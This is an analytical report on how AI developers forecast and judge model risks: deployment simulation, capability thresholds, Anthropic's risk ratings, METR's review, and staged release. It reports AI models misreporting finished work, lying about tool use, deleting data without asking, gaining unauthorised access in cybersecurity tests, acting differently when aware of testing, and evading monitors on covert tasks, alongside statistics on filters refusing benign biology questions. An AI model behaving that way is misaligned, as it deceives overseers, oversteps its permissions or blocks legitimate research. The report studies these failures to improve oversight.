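To find the cause, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that real users had had with GPT-5.4. Since those conversations came from the right users and period, any large gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the artificial setting. To measure how much the choice of conversations mattered, they compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations. The artificial setting accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. With a perfectly realistic setting, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

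Williams and colleagues generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves real users. They suspect this was the main problem and say they have since fixed it. The explanation is plausible for a fault that depends on a browsing tool, but a corrected forecast for a later release would be better evidence.

The method was better at discovering calculator hacking than at forecasting how often it would occur. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it flagged the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before releasing the model. A simulation can reveal a fault by producing enough examples to notice, but an accurate forecast requires it to produce the fault as often as real use does.

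### What the researchers fixed in advance

On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts. They also fixed the 20 categories, the scoring rule, the statistical tests and a measurement period from 7 to 21 days after release. Preregistration like this stops researchers from seeing the results and then choosing whichever measure makes their method look best.

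After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the new forecasts were blind to the results, although the team had not made them entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation. One was in the calculation of the hard-prompt estimates, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

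| Version of the forecasts | Compared with GPT-5.2's rates | Compared with hard-prompt tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with mistakes corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

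Only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, and they did not clearly beat either alternative. The final comparison with hard-prompt tests has a p-value just below the usual 5% threshold, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

The paper reports all of this, but two shorter accounts omit that the method failed to beat the previous model's rates overall. In its public summary, OpenAI described the simulation's advantage on large changes and acknowledged some much larger errors, but left out the overall result. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also left it out, and presented calculator hacking only as a success. A reader of either account alone would trust the method more than the evidence supports.

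The researchers had also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 1 in 35,000. Their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind, which is consistent with the prediction. A fault at exactly that rate would appear about 20 times in such a sample, and the researchers assumed that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least 10 times. (The 3/n rule would give a lower limit, but it applies to a detector that never misses a case.) The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive is that it could detect calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where the fault was fairly common. It might do worse with a subtler fault.

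### Trying the method from outside

OpenAI's conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the study. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll, who both worked on the main study, had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 faults in those replies with OpenAI's figures for real use.

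The WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. If an outsider estimates that a fault occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, the true rate is therefore likely to be between about 1 and 110. Estimates this accurate can separate a common fault from a very rare one, but often can't rank two similar models. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat estimates identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In their comparison, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

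The estimates were much worse for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in many steps. These include calculator hacking, lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They report errors about 37 times as large for these faults as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misaligned behaviours, since these faults make up six of the eight. The errors for the six were also significantly larger in a separate statistical test, so there is better evidence that they are larger than for how much larger they are. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two messages from the user.

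Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal that the model knew a statement was false. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grading model, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misaligned behaviour, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding misbehaviour, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. But they had no real-use rates for the other companies' models, so this shows only that the two tests give similar rankings. The judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model barely changed the order, but the replacement could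 have the same bias.

### What the method cannot see

Deployment simulation provides little information about very rare harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI does not expect its current method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The company therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

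The method also relies on conversations that people had with an older model. A more capable model may attract new kinds of requests, and a new tool may create new ways to fail. The GPT-5 releases were similar enough for old conversations to work fairly well, but Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. Developers can see how people use something new only after releasing it, which is one reason to begin with a limited release. The researchers also found that the failure rate in a typical category varied more while a single model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Changes that OpenAI made to the models' instructions may explain part of this variation.

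Long agent tasks are harder to replay than chats because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have since changed. A developer also can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it deletes something. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. At first, when a judging model was shown a real record beside a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original record, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

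The ChatGPT forecasts exclude many customers, including those who use ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, or the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. They also exclude temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A law firm that uploads contracts through a business account therefore cannot assume that the published rates apply to its work.

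The researchers used the same grading model before and after release, so a forecast may also look accurate only because the grader missed the same faults both times. The grader relies partly on the reasoning that the tested model writes down. If future models reveal less of their intentions there, the grader will miss more faults in both the simulation and real use.

### Forecasts in system cards

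OpenAI has begun to publish such forecasts, but has been slower to publish how they turned out. In April 2026, it estimated a harassment rate of 0.056%, or 56 per 100,000 replies, for GPT-5.5, called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, forecast a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. That is about one-sixth of April's figure, but much of the apparent improvement may come from the measurement. OpenAI had changed its simulation considerably between the two forecasts, and it expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average.

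Because of those changes, OpenAI said in July that it could not fairly check April's forecasts against GPT-5.5's real use, and promised to prioritise such checks in future cards. But it reported that its new simulation of GPT-5.5 typically came within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures show how well OpenAI could reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting how a new one will behave.

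The July card comes closest to reporting an outcome in its section on coding work inside OpenAI. The simulation had indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored its employees' real use of the model. It did not give figures for either increase, so readers cannot calculate the prediction's error.

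The only forecasting section in the September card for GPT-6 Astra covers internal coding work, and OpenAI did not use it to score July's ChatGPT forecasts. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction, accounting only for chance, is roughly 30% to 69%. Astra may have done better only because it noticed the test. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

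OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods for studying how its models behave. In their forum post, the researchers had called for "forecasts with post-release scorecards". To produce a scorecard, a developer has to keep the old grading instructions and run them on the new model's conversations. Otherwise, each time it improves the method, it can no longer check its previous forecasts.

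## Deciding how to treat a model when tests cannot rule out a danger

Developers can't forecast the most serious harms by replaying old conversations. For example, a developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon has no past cases to count, but it still has to decide before release which safeguards the model needs.

The largest developers tie this decision to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it could stand in for the few experts whose scarcity is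 now the main obstacle to developing new ones.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

One success shows that a model has an ability, but a failure is good evidence that it lacks the ability only if a model with that ability would probably have passed.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could help a novice make a weapon, and gives the model a test that a harmless model would always fail. A fail lowers the probability to 2.4% if the testers are skilled enough to get a pass from a dangerous model nine times out of ten, but only to 11% if they are hurried and would get a pass half the time.

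Developers could easily rule out danger in early chatbots because the chatbots failed tests that any dangerous model would pass. Newer models pass those tests, including models that could not guide anyone through building a weapon. If a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and harmless models pass a test 80% of the time while dangerous ones always do, a pass raises that chance to only 24%. The test is saturated, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. The developer needs a harder test that is closer to real weapon-making, but it can't build the weapon to see whether the model's instructions work.

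Anthropic faced both problems with Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted form of the model it released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. The model also scored above 0.80, the level Anthropic considers notable, on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen. On a test of designing DNA fragments that could evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. That result offers limited reassurance, because Anthropic increasingly doubts that scores on this test show whether a design would work in a laboratory, and plans to drop the test for that reason. Anthropic concluded that the model's abilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold".

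A developer is more likely to be able to rule out a danger if it can say what a dangerous model would have to achieve. Anthropic's internal test CoBench gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and asks it to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August 2026 report, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Those scores are good evidence that neither model could replace the research staff, if 85% is the right threshold and the testers drew out the models' best work.

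### When "we cannot rule it out" justifies action

A developer left with an 11% chance of danger doesn't have to settle whether the model is dangerous before it acts. It can compare what the safeguards cost with the harm they would be expected to prevent. Safeguards are worth applying when

p > C / (rH)

where p is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, C is the cost of the safeguards, H is the expected harm from a dangerous model without them, and r is the share of that harm they would avert.

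Suppose safeguards have a cost of 1, the harm would be 50 in the same unit, and the safeguards would avert half of it. They would avert 25 if the model is dangerous, so the developer should apply them when the probability of danger is above 1/25, or 4%. At 11%, the expected benefit is 2.75, nearly three times the cost. At 2.4%, it is 0.6, which is less than the cost. In the earlier example, the developer with hurried testers should therefore apply safeguards and the one with skilled testers need not, although both models failed the test.

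Under this rule, "we cannot rule it out" is too weak a reason to restrict a model if it means only that the probability of danger is above zero. Nobody can rule out any danger completely, so the same reason would justify restricting every model. A developer that relies on the phrase needs at least a rough idea of whether the probability is above the break-even point.

The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the harm and how much of it the safeguards would stop. If the harm were 5,000 instead of 50, the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 0.04%, and few tests could show that it is lower than that. If the harm stayed at 50 but the safeguards stopped only a tenth of it, the break-even point would rise to 20%.

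Developers also have to decide how wide to make their safeguards, and each extension needs its own calculation. Suppose wider filters would raise the cost from 1 to 3 and the share of harm averted from 50% to 60%. The extension adds 2 to the cost and, if the danger is real, averts a further 5 in harm (10% of 50), so it is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 40%. Below that, a developer could still be right to install the narrow filters.

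### The first precautionary classifications

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these protections, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

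Google builds some of this caution into its thresholds by setting an early-warning level below each level it considers dangerous. It reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for help with such weapons.

A developer can use the same approach to avoid a judgement it doesn't trust itself to make. Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 so that it would not have to rely on difficult, subjective assessments of whether the model had crossed the threshold.

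### What Anthropic's latest cards are unsure about

By September 2026, Anthropic was making several such judgements for each model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave these:

| Danger | Judgement | Stated doubt | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Treated as having the ability | "difficult to say with full confidence" | Real-time filters, vetted exemptions, rewards for finding weaknesses, protection against theft |
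| Help with new weapons (CB-2) | Threshold not crossed | "some uncertainty" | Wider biology filters anyway |
| Fully autonomous cyberattacks | Threshold not crossed | Getting closer to it | Extra filters that block some harmless work |
| Automating AI research | Threshold not crossed | Best earlier tests saturated, early signs of faster progress | Continued measurement |
| Catastrophe through misalignment | Low risk | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests | Rating raised from "very low" |

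For known weapons, Anthropic says it may spend less time deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. This is reasonable if no plausible test result would lead Anthropic to remove the safeguards. The remaining risk then depends on how well they work, and Anthropic considers that risk low but "still not negligible".

The judgement on new weapons is harder to defend. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. In September, the company listed four weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misreported published findings, and gave estimates and laboratory plans with unwarranted confidence. Experts also rated how much the model helped them devise catastrophic scenarios, on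 a scale from 0 to 4. None gave it a 4, which meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

In another, less reassuring exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

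This is close to the capability that CB-2 describes, so it is harder to say confidently that the model falls below the threshold. But it doesn't show that the model crosses it. There were only five teams, the plant experts were not the world-leading specialists that the threshold describes, and nobody had to make the plans work in a laboratory. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but gave its general-use form, Fable 5.1, the same wider biology filters as Fable 5. Three weeks later, it made the same judgment about Claude Opus 5.5 and applied the filters to that model too, although the previous Opus model did not have them.

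Anthropic was less explicit about what to do when a manipulation test is inconclusive. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals scored within the range for the company's higher risk tier when planning an online influence campaign. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Both doubts are fair, but an inconclusive result still leaves some probability of danger, and a developer has to weigh that probability against the drawbacks of safeguards, as it does in biology.

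Anthropic judged whether Mythos 5.1 could automate research mainly from its employees' experience of working with the model. The model did not seem close to replacing them. Anthropic had stopped running its older automated tests because recent models had beaten the best human scores on them. METR, which had API access for ten business days, found the model below expert level on the two tasks that needed the most judgement. It tentatively concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

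METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while the model was in development. METR said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic can accurately report in its card that outside findings were consistent with its own determination, but METR did not certify that determination.

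### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic's risk reports combine judgements about models and safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that they would help with known chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research "very low". For new weapons, it wrote "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

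The last rating was the highest of the four. It covered a danger that Anthropic called inherently uncertain and that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Yet the only safeguard the report listed against it was continued monitoring of the models' abilities, with filters as a possibility for later. Opus 4.6, the report's main focus, already had filters aimed at known weapons, which may have given some protection. With stakes that high, though, the cost-and-harm rule would justify fairly expensive safeguards even if the probability of harm were small. Anthropic adopted the wider biology filters in June, with its next generation of models.

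Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. Two weeks earlier, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty.

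A developer can coherently raise its estimate of a risk without changing its main argument if it becomes less confident that the argument is sound. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it has a serious flaw. A developer that is 95% sure of the argument should put the overall chance at about 6 in 10,000. If its confidence falls to 80%, its estimate should more than triple, to about 21 in 10,000.

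The incidents were a good reason for less confidence. Anthropic's case depends partly on its monitoring catching a model that misbehaves, and thezvi points out that the company missed these cases until a similar disclosure from OpenAI prompted it to review old records. He also notes that Anthropic rated one component of the risk, misalignment that someone engineers deliberately, as "low". If the ratings mean the same thing throughout, the overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one component, so the overall rating could not have been "very low" even without the incidents.

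### What "low" means without a number

Anthropic had used similar words for misalignment risk since its first trial report, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The wording then changed as follows:

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
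| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Low |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, as recalled in the card for Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | All of Anthropic's models | Low, raised from very low |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |

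The June and July entries both describe Fable 5. The June card called the model's risk low, but Anthropic wrote in July that it had assessed the risk as very low. The February report was also inconsistent about the risk from automated research, rating it "very low" in the summary and "low" in the supporting argument. If Anthropic uses the two ratings interchangeably in some places, outsiders can't tell how much it meant by changing from one to the other in August.

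Readers may also mistake a change in a risk rating for a change in the risk itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presented the August change in its headline as rising risk. Anthropic said it changed the rating because it had become less certain how large the risk was.

Vague words cause more trouble when an argument combines several of them. In its August report, Anthropic claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, which leaves a 0.4% chance that such misalignment exists and its harm goes unmitigated. Another might take them to mean 10% and 50%, which leaves a 5% chance. With the 4% break-even point from the earlier example, only the second reader would want further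 safeguards.

Other fields attach numbers to such words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as 0 to 1%. AI developers reasonably hesitate to do the same, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a single figure would look more precise than the evidence allows. A developer could avoid that problem by giving a wide range, such as a chance of catastrophe over the next year of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Readers could then see how unsure the developer was and whether its next report changed the range.

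The verbal ratings still show the direction of a change if the developer uses them consistently, and Anthropic publishes the reasoning behind them. In February it also promised to distinguish the risk that its own models add from the risk if every developer behaved as it does, which readers could easily confuse if given a single word.

It would also help to state what result would change a rating. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos Preview in one test of carrying out hidden tasks without alerting a monitor. It succeeded in 22% of attempts with its reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview's comparable best rate was 15% in both settings, against a weaker monitor. Anthropic decided that its claim that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" was not significantly weaker. That may be right, since the company had improved its monitoring, but it compared the new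 rates with the old ones and not with a rate at which it would give up the claim.

### METR's review of the February report

METR agreed with the "very low" rating for automated research but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

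The lowest answer that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. For a danger with a break-even point of 4%, Anthropic could not have determined even from unanimous answers whether the chance was above or below 4%. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting employees write in any percentage.

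METR also doubted that the employees' answers were well calibrated, because its own experiments had shown that software developers misjudge how much AI affects their work. It treated the survey's small size and its framing as lesser problems. Employees read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge employees to understate what the model could do.

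Five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the 11 whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, since the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

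METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. AI could speed up research dramatically if it wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of the research. METR wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

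Anthropic said the five employees had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection. It told METR that the one who gave no direct answer "was clearly answering something different". After receiving METR's criticisms, Anthropic was expected to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. METR therefore dropped those two complaints in a second version of its review, but kept its verdict that the evidence was inadequate.

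METR agreed with the rating because of evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so METR's agreement in April does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for its confidence in February. METR was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not ask for redactions.

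By September, Anthropic's case was stronger in some respects. The company considered dramatic acceleration as well as full replacement of its researchers, and it had a test, CoBench, that models had not yet saturated. But it still called its staff's day-to-day experience the most important factor, and METR's doubts about calibration apply to that too. When Anthropic surveyed employees about Mythos Preview, they reported on average that it made them about four times as productive, which METR suspected was too high.

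### What caution costs

Safeguards that can't distinguish a weapons designer from a vaccine researcher will sometimes block both. The researcher loses time, and society may lose a treatment or a defence against the attack the safeguards are meant to prevent. Blocking this research raises C in the cost-and-harm rule and may also lower r.

Anthropic's first biology filters for Fable 5 turned out to be much broader than the company thought necessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, two months after the launch, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons, so much of the burden still fell on legitimate researchers in those fields.

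Outsiders have begun to measure how often these precautions block harmless questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests models on 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless questions to the most dangerous topics. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model answering about 37% of the benign prompts in October and 57% in early November. Some of these prompts were deliberately chosen to be close to the boundary between benign and dangerous, so ordinary users probably meet fewer refusals. Even so, in November the model failed to answer more than two-fifths of the questions that SecureBio thinks should be open to everyone.

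On most of Anthropic's services, a request that triggers Fable 5.1's filters goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic has also said that it is keeping a wider safety margin in cybersecurity while it works on making its filters more accurate. It called this margin temporary for Opus 5.5.

More accurate filters make caution easier to justify. In the worked example, safeguards with a downside of 1 were worthwhile above a 4% chance of danger. If false alarms made up the whole downside, and the developer removed 85% of them without letting through any more dangerous requests, the break-even point would fall to 0.6%. The objection that caution has a large downside is therefore strongest against broad, inaccurate filters, and it gives a developer a reason to improve them before considering removing them.

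### Thresholds that move

A threshold commits a developer in advance to act when a model reaches a certain level, but the commitment is weaker if the developer can redraw the threshold once a model gets there. thezvi expects Anthropic and other leading developers to redraw a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to add safeguards when a model stays below it but is obviously dangerous. On this view, outsiders should treat the thresholds as a guide to what developers worry about, not as a promise.

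Anthropic has changed its policy often. Its version list shows new versions taking effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, and links to marked-up copies so anyone can see what changed.

One change concerned new biological and chemical weapons. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 could not yet "provide uplift to already well-resourced actors" in making them. The later threshold is whether a model can replace scarce human experts. A model could be very useful to a well-funded team without replacing its best scientist, so one that would have failed February's test could pass the new one, although Anthropic presented the new wording as a clarification.

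Developers need some freedom to revise thresholds. They wrote the first ones before anyone had seen the models in question, and a developer that can never relax a rule will be reluctant to write a strict one. thezvi accepts this but argues that relaxing a rule should be harder than it is, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. The narrower threshold did not lead to weaker protection here, since Anthropic widened its biology filters over the same period. But Anthropic chose to do this without finding that its policy required it, so it may find the wider filters easier to withdraw.

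A threshold can also be so hard to measure that a developer learns only afterwards that a model has crossed it. For automated research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. It admits that its measures lag, which would make a very recent acceleration hard to detect, and it has not published many of them because it considers them sensitive.

When developers change a threshold, they could make the change easier to judge by reporting whether the next model would have crossed the old one. Mythos 5.1 might have. The biologists gave it a median rating of 2, meaning that it "saves expert meaningful time", which sounds much like the uplift that Anthropic had said in February its model could not provide.

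## Releasing a model in stages and withdrawing it

After choosing a model's safeguards, a developer can limit the harm from any remaining mistakes by releasing the model to a few people first. This gives the developer a chance to find faults the tests missed before many people depend on the model. How much the developer learns depends on who the early users are, how much they use the model, and whether anyone is looking for faults.

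### The usual stages

| Stage | What the developer learns | Who bears most of the risk | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | The developer, and anyone who relies on what the model builds there | Mostly, but it has to find whatever the model changed |
| Outside testers | Dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards that staff missed | The developer and testers, if the tests are properly isolated | Yes |
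| Vetted partners | How useful the model is to specialists, and which legitimate work the safeguards block | The partners and the people whose data they hold | Yes, by closing a small number of accounts |
| Paying users | Everyday faults and the first serious attempts at misuse | Users and the people their work affects | It can end access, but not reverse harm already done |
| Everyone | Rare faults, unexpected uses and effects on society | The public, including people who never use the model | As above, with more people dependent on the model |
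| Published weights | What others discover when they study or alter the model | The public | No |

Developers often skip, merge or reorder these stages. While a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it by cutting off access, which prevents further use but can't undo the effects of bad medical advice someone has followed or delete attack code someone has saved. A developer gives up even this control when it publishes the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy can keep running the model and train away its safeguards.

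Internal use can endanger outsiders too. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post critical of such delays, Anthropic began using its first Mythos model internally on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, describes heavy use of Claude Mythos Preview for coding and other work, sometimes without frequent human involvement. Anthropic considered whether a model used this way might plant hidden weaknesses in code or tamper with its successors' training data. Anthropic had already seen the model take improper actions to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had concealed what they were doing.

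Outside testers often have little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles the testing periods that developers and testers have published. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. Under a European Union code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Developers who name outside testers in a system card should therefore also report how long those testers had.

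### How large a stage has to be

A small pilot will find common faults but will probably miss rare ones. A fault that occurs once in 100 conversations would appear about 100 times in a pilot of 10,000 conversations. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in that pilot, and about a 95% chance of appearing in a pilot of 300,000.

Someone also has to notice the fault and report it. If users report one case in ten, the developer needs about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report of the rarer fault.

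A clean pilot does limit how badly the next stage is likely to go. If the pilot had n conversations and the next stage is k times as large, the 3/n rule puts the 95% upper bound on the expected number of failures at about

(3/n) × kn = 3k

A developer that makes each stage ten times the size of the last can therefore plan for up to about 30 failures in the next one, whatever the size of the pilot. If it goes straight from 10,000 conversations to 10 million, it has to plan for up to 3,000. A developer may be able to tolerate 30 rude replies but probably not 30 deleted databases, so it needs smaller steps or evidence from other tests if it is worried about severe faults.

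This calculation assumes that new users will behave like the earlier ones. Security engineers at a bank might hold 300,000 conversations with a model without asking it about an eating disorder. Deployment simulation can cover some of these missing uses before release, but neither method includes attackers who are waiting for the public version.

### GPT-2

OpenAI made staged release widely known with GPT-2, a text-writing model it announced in February 2019. The company said it would withhold the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Instead, it published the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters (the model's adjustable internal values). It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI could not take back any version it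 published, so it started with the weakest and watched for misuse before publishing the next.

By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners had found that people considered the model's writing fairly convincing, and that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it did not consider accurate enough to use alone. Two computer science graduates had published their own model of the same size in August, so OpenAI's delay could have kept such a model from the public for only a few months.

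Critics, including other AI researchers, accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. The lack of observed misuse doesn't show whether they were right, because GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI released the full model when the evidence failed to support its concern, as a developer with genuine doubts should. But the warning also brought the company a lot of attention. Readers could have told caution from promotion more easily if OpenAI had said in February what evidence would lead it to release the full model or withhold it.

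### Limited releases in 2026

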